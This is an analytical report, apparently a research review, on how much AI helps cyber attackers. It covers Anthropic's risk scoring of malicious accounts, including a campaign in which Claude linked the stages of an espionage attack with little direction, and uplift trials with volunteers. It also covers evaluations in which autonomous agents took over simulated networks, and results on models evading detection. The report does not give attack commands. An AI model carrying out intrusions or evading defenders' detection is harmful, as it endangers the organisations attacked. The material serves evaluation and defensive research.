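The drawback of adding the points is that the total does not predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Very different cases can also get the same score. A criminal who stole a hospital's records with a little help from a chatbot might get 15 points for threat, 8 for vulnerability and 30 for impact, which also makes 53. By contrast, the multiplicative model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates damage and uses repeated simulation to show how uncertain the estimate is.

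### Weak correlations with skill

To test whether skill predicted risk, Guru and colleagues removed the points for technical sophistication from each account's risk score and compared them with the remaining points. The correlation was 0.28, which means sophistication accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an account used correlated just as weakly with its risk score, at 0.27.

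More skilled attackers didn't use many more techniques. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

These results are weaker evidence against the importance of skill than they appear. The rest of the score includes clarity of intent and choice of interface, and there is little reason to expect skilled people to score higher on either. For example, a novice who types out a plan to rob a bank has very clear intent. Skill could therefore have a large effect on whether an attack works and still correlate only weakly with the total score.

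Errors in grading would also weaken the correlation. Claude might underrate an expert who gives short instructions, or overrate a novice who pastes in someone else's code. If only half the variation in each of the two measures reflected real differences between accounts, and the errors were independent, a true correlation of 0.56 would appear as 0.28. But the errors may not be independent, because both measures draw on the same account's activity. A dramatic record could raise both scores and make the correlation too high.

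Another problem is that the sample includes only people who were caught. Suppose that among 100 attackers, 40 are unskilled and do little harm, 40 are skilled and do serious harm, 10 are unskilled but do serious harm, and 10 are skilled but do little harm. The correlation between skill and harm is 0.6. Now suppose Anthropic misses half of the first group, because they leave too little detail to analyse, and half of the second, because they hide well. If it catches everyone else, the correlation in its records falls to 0.33. The real catch rates are unknown, and different rates could raise the correlation instead.

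The tasks attackers gave Claude were a better guide to their risk scores. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement averaged 56.4, almost ten points above the overall average, and Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted risk nearly as well. They attribute this to the riskiest actors using AI for hands-on work inside a network as well as for preparation. But their scoring also puts lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight, which may account for part of the gap.

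### Why the espionage campaign scored 100

GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, got the maximum score with 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a comparable range, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration, meaning that Claude linked the stages of the attack with little direction. ATT&CK cannot show this, because an attacker who types every command gets the same list of techniques as one who leaves an agent to choose and run the same commands. The study identifies several behaviours without an ATT&CK entry of their own, including orchestrating a whole attack, deciding in real time where to go next, executing without human involvement and choosing targets autonomously.

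The researchers' method could count only ATT&CK techniques, so the fact that all 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK categories doesn't show that the catalogue was complete.

ARiES doesn't measure orchestration separately either. A score of 100 requires full marks for threat, vulnerability and impact, so it also reflects the group's intent, its state backing and its breaches of government bodies. It presumably also requires full marks for technical sophistication, so the study's most dangerous actor was probably among its most skilled, which makes the campaign a poor example of AI replacing skill.

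MITRE has changed the catalogue since the study. In April 2026, it split the Defense Evasion tactic, which about 84 percent of the accounts had used, in two, so later counts by tactic will not be directly comparable. The October version added AI-enabled techniques, but to capture orchestration, investigators would need to record how many steps an agent took between human decisions, as well as the fact that an attacker used AI.

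Some of that information may be recoverable from victims' systems. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces. Guru and colleagues expect scaffolds to become the main difference between high-risk and low-risk actors, but a sophisticated scaffold would not prove that its user was skilled. Attackers already use ready-made scaffolds, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026).

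### The rise in medium-risk accounts

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without becoming more skilled themselves.

Almost all the accounts rated "medium or higher" were rated medium. The American telecommunications company Verizon published an earlier version of the results, covering 793 accounts up to February 2026, in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Fewer than 1 percent of those accounts, at most seven, were rated high or critical. Unless the rating changed greatly between the two versions, the rise came from accounts moving from low to medium.

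Better detection of medium-risk attackers could produce the same rise without any change in the attackers themselves. Suppose there are 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 medium-risk attackers in each half of the year, and Anthropic catches 200 of the low-risk ones in each half. If it catches 100 medium-risk attackers in the first half and 250 in the second, the medium-risk share of the records rises from 33 to 56 percent. That would be a large improvement in detection, so better detection may not explain the whole rise.

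Detection may also affect the scores directly. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals in Anthropic's risk rating. An account could score higher for the same behaviour if the detectors were more sensitive.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but they also found changes in attackers' goals. Searches for accounts inside a network rose 8.9 percent and automated data theft rose 6.2 percent, while phishing fell 8.6 percent and the development of malware and other capabilities fell 12 percent. These changes are reasonable evidence that attackers shifted towards later stages of an attack, although detectors aimed at those stages would produce a similar pattern. The median number of techniques stayed at 16.

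Verizon could compare attackers' use of Claude with actual breaches, which is not possible with Anthropic's scores. Phishing made up 44 percent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, yet its share of breaches had barely moved in several years. Verizon takes this as a sign that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. The comparison is limited because Verizon's breach data end in October 2025, only a month or two into the second half of Anthropic's study.

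Verizon also checked whether AI was giving attackers access to unusual methods. For each technique, it counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that used it. The median was 55, and less than 2.5 percent of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. Verizon concludes that AI mainly automates and scales methods that defenders already know. But a method familiar to defenders can be new to the person using it, so the skill required could still have fallen a lot.

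### Observed skill and required skill

Guru and colleagues report that more low-skill and mid-skill actors used Claude in live operations during the second half of the study. Anthropic goes further and says AI can now carry out work inside a network for less sophisticated actors who once lacked the knowledge to do it.

Both statements are based on observed skill, the ability of the people who attacked. This can differ greatly from the skill an attack requires. For example, experts who use Claude to write simple password-guessing scripts have high observed skill, even though the attack requires little.

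A weak correlation between skill and success also provides little evidence about the minimum skill required. Suppose lateral movement with Claude requires a skill of 6 out of 10, and only people at 6 or above attempt it. Skill and success might be unrelated among those who try, because they all have enough skill. An analyst could conclude that skill doesn't matter, even though nobody below 6 could have succeeded.

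A single success by someone who clearly lacks training is more informative, because it shows that the minimum skill needed is no higher than that person's. The attack on the Mexican water utility that Dragos helped investigate is close to such a case. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* reports that an attacker with no demonstrated expertise in industrial control systems found and pursued a route towards them within hours of entering the utility's ordinary network. However, the attacker may have had expertise that investigators never saw, and pursuing a route to the equipment is easier than taking control of it.

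Larger collections of successes can mislead if they leave out the failures. Suppose far more novices than experts try the same attack with AI:

| Operators | Attempts | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Experts | 100 | 80% | 80 |

Novices would account for 86 percent of the successes, even though 95 percent of novices failed. A report based only on the successes would make it seem that anyone could carry out the attack. A defender has to deal with the 500 successes, but also needs the failure rate to see how much skill still helps.

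Measuring required skill therefore takes a record of every attempt, including failures, by people whose ability is known independently of the attack. Analysts could then choose a success rate, such as 20 percent, and find the least skilled group that reaches it with AI against a given type of target. Comparing that group with the least skilled group that reaches the same rate without AI would show how far AI had lowered the skill requirement. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike warned in October that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous within 12 months. That forecast may well be right, but it is a judgement about where the technology is going and has no such record to support it.

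Anthropic could provide part of the record from data it already has. It could publish how many of the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had low grades for operator skill, with skill graded separately from task difficulty, and how many of their attempts worked. Claude often receives an error message when a command fails, so the logs should contain many of the failures. The operators' true ability is harder to establish because it isn't tested before they attack. Work histories or evidence gathered after arrests could help establish it for a few of them. Researchers who run experiments with novices can measure ability in advance.

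## Controlled trials of people with and without AI

To find out what AI adds to an attacker's ability, researchers can run an uplift trial. They check volunteers' skill, group them into tiers, and randomly assign the people in each tier to work with or without AI. The control group works without AI but keeps ordinary tools such as a search engine. Everyone gets the same challenges and time limit. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be keener or more skilled than people who don't.

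The simplest estimate of uplift is the completion rate with AI minus the completion rate without it. If 48 percent of novices finish a challenge with AI and 30 percent finish without it, uplift is 18 percentage points.

### Choosing a fair comparison

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early study at Meta that did not use random assignment. The study tested 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a similar one with Meta's Llama 3 405B model. With the model, the non-experts completed 22 percent more phases and the experts 6 percent fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced either one.

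Because everyone worked without AI first, practice could have raised the second score. Wan and colleagues note that the second hour sometimes overlapped with participants' meetings, which could have lowered that score. If half the participants had started with AI, these effects would have largely cancelled out.

The uplift measured in a randomised trial depends on what the AI is compared with. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, in fields from biology to cybersecurity. Some had given their control groups only basic internet search, while others had allowed human experts or other software, so readers need to know which was used to interpret an uplift figure. One interviewee also warned of a "boiling frog" problem when the comparison keeps shifting. If researchers test each new model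 against the one before it, and five models in a row each add 5 percentage points to the completion rate, every comparison looks modest even though the rate has risen by 25 points.

Cheating is a bigger risk than in a drug trial, because anyone in the control group can open a free chatbot. If AI really raises completion from 30 to 48 percent and a third of the control group secretly uses it, the control group's rate rises to 36 percent and the measured uplift falls from 18 points to 12. Participants also know whether they have AI, and their expectations of it may make them try harder or give up sooner. The AI can also change while keeping the same name. One interviewee's team was planning a cybersecurity experiment when it noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests.

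Researchers can't recruit real criminals for these trials. A volunteer who works for a day in a lab may be a fair stand-in for a casual attacker, but not for a gang that would spend months on a valuable target.

### What 157 people could show

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's trial to find out how much AI helps people below expert level. Participants had eight hours for challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The trial had three attack chains, each a series of questions that took the participant through an attack from start to finish. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

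On the easiest chain, Aguirre and colleagues estimated an uplift of 5 percentage points for participants with a technical background, compared with 18 points for novices. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant.

A rough calculation shows that a trial of this size can't estimate AI's effect on novices precisely. Suppose 80 of the 157 participants were novices, half of them had AI, and 30 percent of those without AI finished the easiest chain. If the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference would run from about −3 to 39 points, which is consistent with AI having no effect on novices or more than doubling their completion rate.

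On the same assumptions, the trial would miss a true uplift of 18 points about six times in ten. It would need roughly 220 novices, more than the number of participants in all tiers combined, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that uplift. So the lack of statistical significance is weak evidence that AI didn't help. The comparison between tiers is even less reliable. Novices gained 13 points more than technical participants, but the margin of error on that difference would be about 30 points either way.

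AI could still make a difference to hard attacks even though almost no one completed the two harder chains. If none of 78 people with AI finish a chain, the true completion rate could still be nearly 4 percent, which would mean nearly 400 successes if 10,000 people tried.

A biology trial had the same difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2 percent of novices with AI completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The trial had 153 participants, so these percentages represent about four people and five people, respectively.

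Counting partial progress gives more information from a hard challenge. Aguirre and colleagues did this and found that novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally with every task. This could matter more in real life than in the trial, because the volunteers had already agreed to spend a day on the problem, whereas many would-be attackers presumably give up in the first hour.

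Results on later questions are harder to interpret. If AI helps weaker participants get past the early questions, the AI group that reaches the later ones will include more weak participants than the control group does. This difference could make AI appear to stop helping on the later questions even if it still helps.

The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40 percent of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. An estimate for attackers limited to commercial chatbots should include these delays, but the trial probably understates uplift for attackers with an unrestricted model.

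A trial could measure how much refusals hinder participants by randomly giving some of them the same model without its safeguards. This would be better than comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't, because people who get further into an attack ask for more dangerous things and so might be refused more often.

### Timing only the people who finish

Aguirre and colleagues found that, among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Such figures could mislead even in a much larger trial, because AI can change who finishes as well as how fast they work.

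Suppose AI makes everyone exactly twice as fast and the time limit is eight hours. The table shows five people of varying ability, first without AI and then with it. (In a real trial, these would be two similar groups.)

| Person | Hours needed without AI | Hours needed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 4 |
| D | 12 (runs out of time) | 6 |
| E | 16 (runs out of time) | 8 |

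Without AI, three of the five people finish, taking six hours on average. With AI, all five finish, taking 4.6 hours on average. Everyone works twice as fast with AI, but comparing the two averages gives a speed-up of only 1.3, because the second average includes D and E, who are slower and finish only with AI.

Comparing only the people who finish can also overstate how much AI speeds people up. If AI speeds nobody up but gives C bad advice that makes C give up, only A and B finish with AI, and they take five hours on average. AI then appears to make people 1.2 times faster, although its only effect was to stop C from finishing.

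In RAND's easiest chain, AI seems to have helped more people finish, especially novices. If those extra finishers were slow, the 2.2 figure is too low. But so few people finished that one or two unusual participants could also account for much of that figure.

Researchers can avoid the problem by counting everyone, including people who don't finish. In the example, the middle person of the five takes eight hours without AI and four with it, which gives the correct speed-up of 2. This works only if more than half of each group finishes. Otherwise, researchers can compare how many people have finished after each hour. After four hours in the example, one in five people have finished without AI and three in five with it.

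The same bias may explain a surprising result from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest in November 2025. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 that did not use AI. Among teams that solved a given challenge, those with AI were 1.4 times faster overall but 4.1 times faster in the top 5 percent. Hack The Box concludes that the speed advantage grows with expertise.

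However, AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human-only rate overall, but at only 1.69 times the human-only rate in the top 5 percent. The AI teams that solved challenges probably included many that would have failed without AI, and their slow times would lower the overall speed-up. This would happen much less in the top 5 percent, where most teams could solve the challenges without AI. Some of the gap between the speed-ups of 1.4 and 4.1 could therefore come from differences in which teams solved the challenges.

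It is unclear whether AI made teams faster or slower overall. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were slightly slower on average among all teams that solved challenges. Hack The Box used median times, and a few very slow AI teams could raise the average without changing the median.

NeuroGrid wasn't a controlled trial, because teams chose whether to use AI. The 120 that did may have been more serious competitors than the human-only teams. Of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge, 54 percent solved nothing. Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training, and its report recommends more training.

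### Giving the challenges to an agent

Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, with prompts that contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour.

The trial's participants probably did so much worse partly because a trial of chat assistants measures how well people can ask for advice, understand it and carry it out. The model may be capable of much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, but the models often did better still when working alone. An agent avoids much of the loss that comes from relying on a person to request and follow the model's advice.

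The rerun is weak evidence of how reliably a real novice could get the same result, because nobody randomly assigned novices to use Claude Code. Researchers who had designed the challenges operated Claude Code themselves. A novice might fail to complete the installation, miss that a process had hung, or believe the agent if it wrongly reported success.

Sperisen and colleagues saw one model take advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the same target. They treat this as a warning to organisations that clean up incompletely after an attack. It also means that anyone repeating such tests has to reset the target between runs, or the later model gets a head start.

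A trial with novices could be small if the agent works as well for them as it did for RAND. If eight of ten novices with the agent finished a hard attack chain and none of ten without it did, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 trials. A third group using the same model in a chat window would show how much of the gain came from the agent.

The experiment in *Beyond Automation* comes closest to this. The researchers recruited 40 people and paired them by experience in penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). In each pair, one person chosen at random could use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, and the other had no AI. Everyone spent eight hours attacking an identical test network. All 40 got into its outermost part, so they were clearly not novices.

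In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent found more weaknesses and scored higher when the researchers weighted the weaknesses by severity. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent reached the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference, calculated without accounting for the pairing, is about 24 to 76 percentage points. The effect was large enough to detect with 40 participants. However, the highest individual score came from someone working without AI.

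The agent working alone scored 76, higher than the average of 66 for people using it, but it did not reach the internal network. The researchers ran the agent alone only once, and seven of the 20 people using it also failed to reach that network. If the agent alone had the same chance of success as they did, a single run would fail 35 percent of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that people add depth to an attack rather than volume.

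The logs give better evidence that people mattered. One tester told the agent to leave a target where it had stalled, and the agent then found a way in elsewhere. The unsupervised agent kept working on that target. Another tester rejected the agent's conclusion that it had run out of options, and the agent went on to reach internal machines. A third tester accepted a similar conclusion and stopped.

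These logs also show how much attention an agent can take up. Everyone handed over the whole task at the start, yet together they intervened 1,131 times, or about once every eight and a half minutes per person. Almost half of these interventions involved telling the agent what to do next. An operator who works like this could not supervise many campaigns at once, even if humans performed only a tiny share of the actions. But slightly more than half of the interventions were replies to the agent, so a scaffold that required less user input might have taken up less attention.

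*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is the only study here of a complete novice working with an AI agent, and it has one participant. The participant was one of the paper's two authors, a computer science student at the University of Klagenfurt who had never tried hacking. With the agent, the student solved four of five challenges from an Austrian competition and gave up on the last after ten hours and 20 attempts.

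The comparison group was 29 people who had tried the same challenges and reported their own times. The student took seven hours on one challenge, compared with the group's average of 1.8 hours, and one hour on another, compared with 2.3. Nobody knows what the student would have solved without the agent, and the student's roughly six years of work with computer systems must have helped. More than two thirds of the comparison group had also used AI in their own work. The study shows that a newcomer can make progress with an agent, but it can't be used to estimate uplift.

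### Who gains most

Most of the results so far suggest that AI helps less skilled people more:

| Study | Measure | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Change in phases completed | +22% | −6% |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Change in completion of the easiest chain | +18 points | +5 points |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Speed-up among finishers | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Hack The Box | Solve rate with AI divided by rate without | 3.2 (all teams) | 1.69 (top 5%) |
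| Hack The Box | Speed-up among solvers | 1.4 (all teams) | 4.1 (top 5%) |

Another small study, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, had a similar result. It set eight attack tasks for 38 novices, who made 101 attempts. With AI-written code, they got 0.88 steps further on average than with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared results task by task, was not statistically significant. It estimated a 59 percent chance (interval 46 to 72) that a random person with the code would do better than a random person without it, where 50 percent means no difference. Eight tasks are very few for that kind of analysis.

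Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 percent of the gap to the top performers. Chance could explain part of this. Someone who would normally complete five steps but manages only three on a bad day will probably do better next time, with or without AI. If Che and colleagues ranked people by their results without AI, the bottom of the ranking would include many people who had just had a bad day.

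NeuroGrid is the only one of these studies in which more skilled participants seem to have gained most, and only in speed. The lower-ranked teams had the largest advantage in solve rate, although IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) gives the impression that AI made beginners worse. Hack The Box worries that beginners solve more challenges without learning to check the AI's work. That matters to an employer, but much less to an attacker who only needs the attack to succeed.

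The contest's tiers also reflect results rather than experience, so a team of beginners with a very good agent could have finished in the top 5 percent and counted as elite.

How hard the challenges are can decide which group gains most, even if AI gives everyone the same help. Suppose a person's chance of success depends on their skill minus the difficulty of the task, following the S-shaped logistic curve that test designers often use, and AI adds one unit of skill to everyone. With a novice three units below an expert, the chances might be:

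| Task and person | Without AI | With AI | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, novice | 27% | 50% | 23 points | 1.9 |
| Easy task, expert | 88% | 95% | 7 points | 1.1 |
| Hard task, novice | 1.8% | 4.7% | 3 points | 2.6 |
| Hard task, expert | 27% | 50% | 23 points | 1.9 |

On the easy task, the novice gains most because the expert would nearly always have succeeded without AI. This closely resembles RAND's easiest chain. On the hard task, the expert gains most in percentage points, but the novice still gains most as a ratio. Two studies of the same AI could therefore reach opposite conclusions about who gains most because one used harder challenges, or because one measured the difference in success rates and the other measured their ratio.

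The ratio also depends on which teams are counted. NeuroGrid's overall ratio of 3.2 covers every team that attempted a challenge. Among teams that solved at least one, the solve rates were 27 percent with AI and 16 percent without, a ratio of 1.7. Leaving out the teams that solved nothing removes more than half of the human-only teams but only about a quarter of the AI teams, so the lower ratio omits much of the advantage of using AI.

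"Novice" also means different things in different studies. Meta's novices had technical jobs, and the Klagenfurt student had years of experience with computer systems. Skill with AI varies separately from hacking skill. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trial that sorts people only by hacking skill would put a novice who has never used generative AI in the same tier as one who uses agents every day, and the tier's average might not describe either of them.

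## Tests of AI agents working without people

Trials with volunteers measure a person and a model together, but researchers can also test an agent alone. They give it a goal and some tools, offer no help, and record how far it gets. The human share of effort during the run is zero whether the agent succeeds or fails, so these tests instead measure how difficult a task the agent can finish by itself.

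The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the newest result, from a cyber range it built, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026.

### A range with no planted way in

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI designed it with the security company SpecterOps and the NCSC. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no weak route deliberately built in for models to find. AISI gave the models only an objective, which was to take administrative control of the company's research systems, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

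| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which shows that it usually succeeds but doesn't prove that it always does. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20.

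The lack of a planted route matters for judging autonomy. When people build a route into a range, they guarantee that a solution exists, and the agent only has to find it. In Zero Energy, nobody had designed an attack, so the agents had to work one out themselves. AISI reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

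However, the result covers less than a full break-in, because a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started as if an attacker already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside the network and starting from a foothold separately.

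The simulated company also had no cloud systems and no real users. Most organisations have both, and attackers often get in through their users. A small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search, so it is hard to say whether a real company would be easier or harder to attack.

### How researchers calculate a time horizon

A range shows whether a model can get through one particular network. To compare models over several years, researchers need many tasks on a common scale. The research non-profit METR proposed such a scale for software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), rating each task by how long a human expert takes to do it.

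To measure a model's time horizon, researchers time experts on a set of tasks, or estimate how long experts would take. They run the model on each task, record how often it succeeds, and fit a curve of success rate against expert time. The time horizon is the expert time at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate.

Suppose a model's chance of success on a task that takes an expert t minutes is:

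p = 1 / (1 + t/64)

| Expert time | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 20% |

This model has a time horizon of 64 minutes at a 50 percent success rate, 16 minutes at 80 percent, and 39 seconds at 99 percent. A horizon therefore means little without its success rate, and the relevant rate is higher for an attacker who gets only one attempt than for one who can retry repeatedly.

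An AI's measured horizon also depends on which experts set the human times. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) took its human times from a hacking contest and used the top 1 percent of teams as a reference. Slower teams would have made every task look longer and given the same AI a longer horizon.

### A doubling time that kept falling

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applied the method to tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws in a self-contained system. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Under that limit, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

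In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The horizon would multiply by 2.8 each year at the first rate and by 5.9 at the second. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours would take more than three years at the first rate and just under two at the second.

Two models then exceeded both trends. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, solved every task of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 had not been the strongest model at hacking when it came out, so only part of the gap between the two reflects progress during those six months. AISI said it was unclear whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

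The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, which use different tasks. The doubling time depends more on the period measured than on which models are included. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling time of 207 days (about seven months) for 2019 to 2025, but about three months in an exploratory fit to models from 2024 alone.

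The human times are a weaker part of the estimate. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks lasted eight hours or more, and few of those times came from people doing the tasks.

If every expert time were twice the true value, every horizon would be doubled as well, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error only in the times for long tasks would change the doubling time. For example, if the horizon appears to rise from 15 minutes to 8 hours in 23.5 months, it has doubled five times, or once every 4.7 months. If the tasks listed at 8 hours really take experts 4 hours, the horizon has doubled only four times, or once every 5.9 months.

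### When a model solves everything

Estimating a model's time horizon requires some tasks that it fails. If the model solves even the longest tasks every time, the data don't show where its success rate starts to fall, so a horizon of 15 hours can't be distinguished from one of 1,000 hours.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly reached that point. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, AISI could not calculate horizons for the newest models.

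Six tasks also can't show much about long tasks in general. A model that can solve only 80 percent of all possible eight-hour tasks would still solve all of a random six about a quarter of the time.

The token limit keeps the horizons measurable and comparable but makes them a poor guide to what an attacker could do. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the limit. AISI's horizons partly measure how much a model can do with a small token budget, and an attacker can pay for a larger one.

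METR's scale has a similar ceiling. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to estimate when agents could handle work lasting months. It follows METR's rule of leaving out every model with a 50 percent horizon above 16 hours.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built its ranges because an attack requires many different steps in a row, while a short task tests one skill at a time. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system.

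| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With so few attempts, the improvement from three to six could easily be chance. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is more informative, because no model had finished that range before. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, so its failure there was not clear evidence of weakness against industrial equipment.

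The results also depend on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, its paper on the two ranges, found that each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. An agent that fails at 100 million tokens may therefore succeed at a billion.

The step counts don't show how the work would be divided between an agent and a person. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, but this doesn't mean that a person would have to do the other ten, for a human share of 31 percent. The steps differ in length, and an agent that gets stuck might need help with only one step before it finishes the rest alone, or it might get stuck again at the next.

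In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, AISI tested cheaper models that anyone can download and modify. The best of them, GLM-5.2, got about as far on The Last Ones as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI could not tell whether such models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a step or because they lost track of a long plan. An operator who knows little about hacking could still help a model keep track of its plan.

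### Networks that nobody defends

The two older ranges have no defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated software that protects individual machines, but no security team to watch the network or respond. AISI's results show that agents can get through these networks, but not that they could do so undetected.

Defenders would change the results most for slow agents. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra finished every run on the undefended range, with median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours. If defenders had a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping an attack in each hour, a 15.4-hour run would have a 45 percent chance of finishing and a 42.6-hour run would have an 11 percent chance.

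The AI security company Irregular found signs that evading detection is a separate skill from carrying out attacks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success on multistage attacks rose from 27 to 59 percent, but success at evading detection barely changed, from 51 to 52 percent. If that pattern holds for other models, results from undefended ranges will overstate progress against well-monitored networks.

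Irregular also gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real software and devices, with no planted flaws. It solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the hardest category and did not succeed against any fully hardened target. Weaker defenses in Zero Energy partly explain the different result there. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and had installed no security updates from September or later.

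A few researchers have added a live opponent. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), an AI defender enters each range 30 minutes before the attacking agent, and the whole session lasts about six hours. The study was designed to test whether agents could imitate particular hacking groups. Six hours would be too short for a typical Zero Energy run, so researchers using this kind of test could mistake a slow attack for a failed one.

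AISI describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9. That is right for the network tested, because more tokens, better scaffolds or human help could all improve performance. But the models might do worse against a company with an alert security team.

### Why a time horizon is not a human share

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do alone. The human share depends on which tasks a campaign contains, so campaigns that use agents with the same horizon can have almost any human share.

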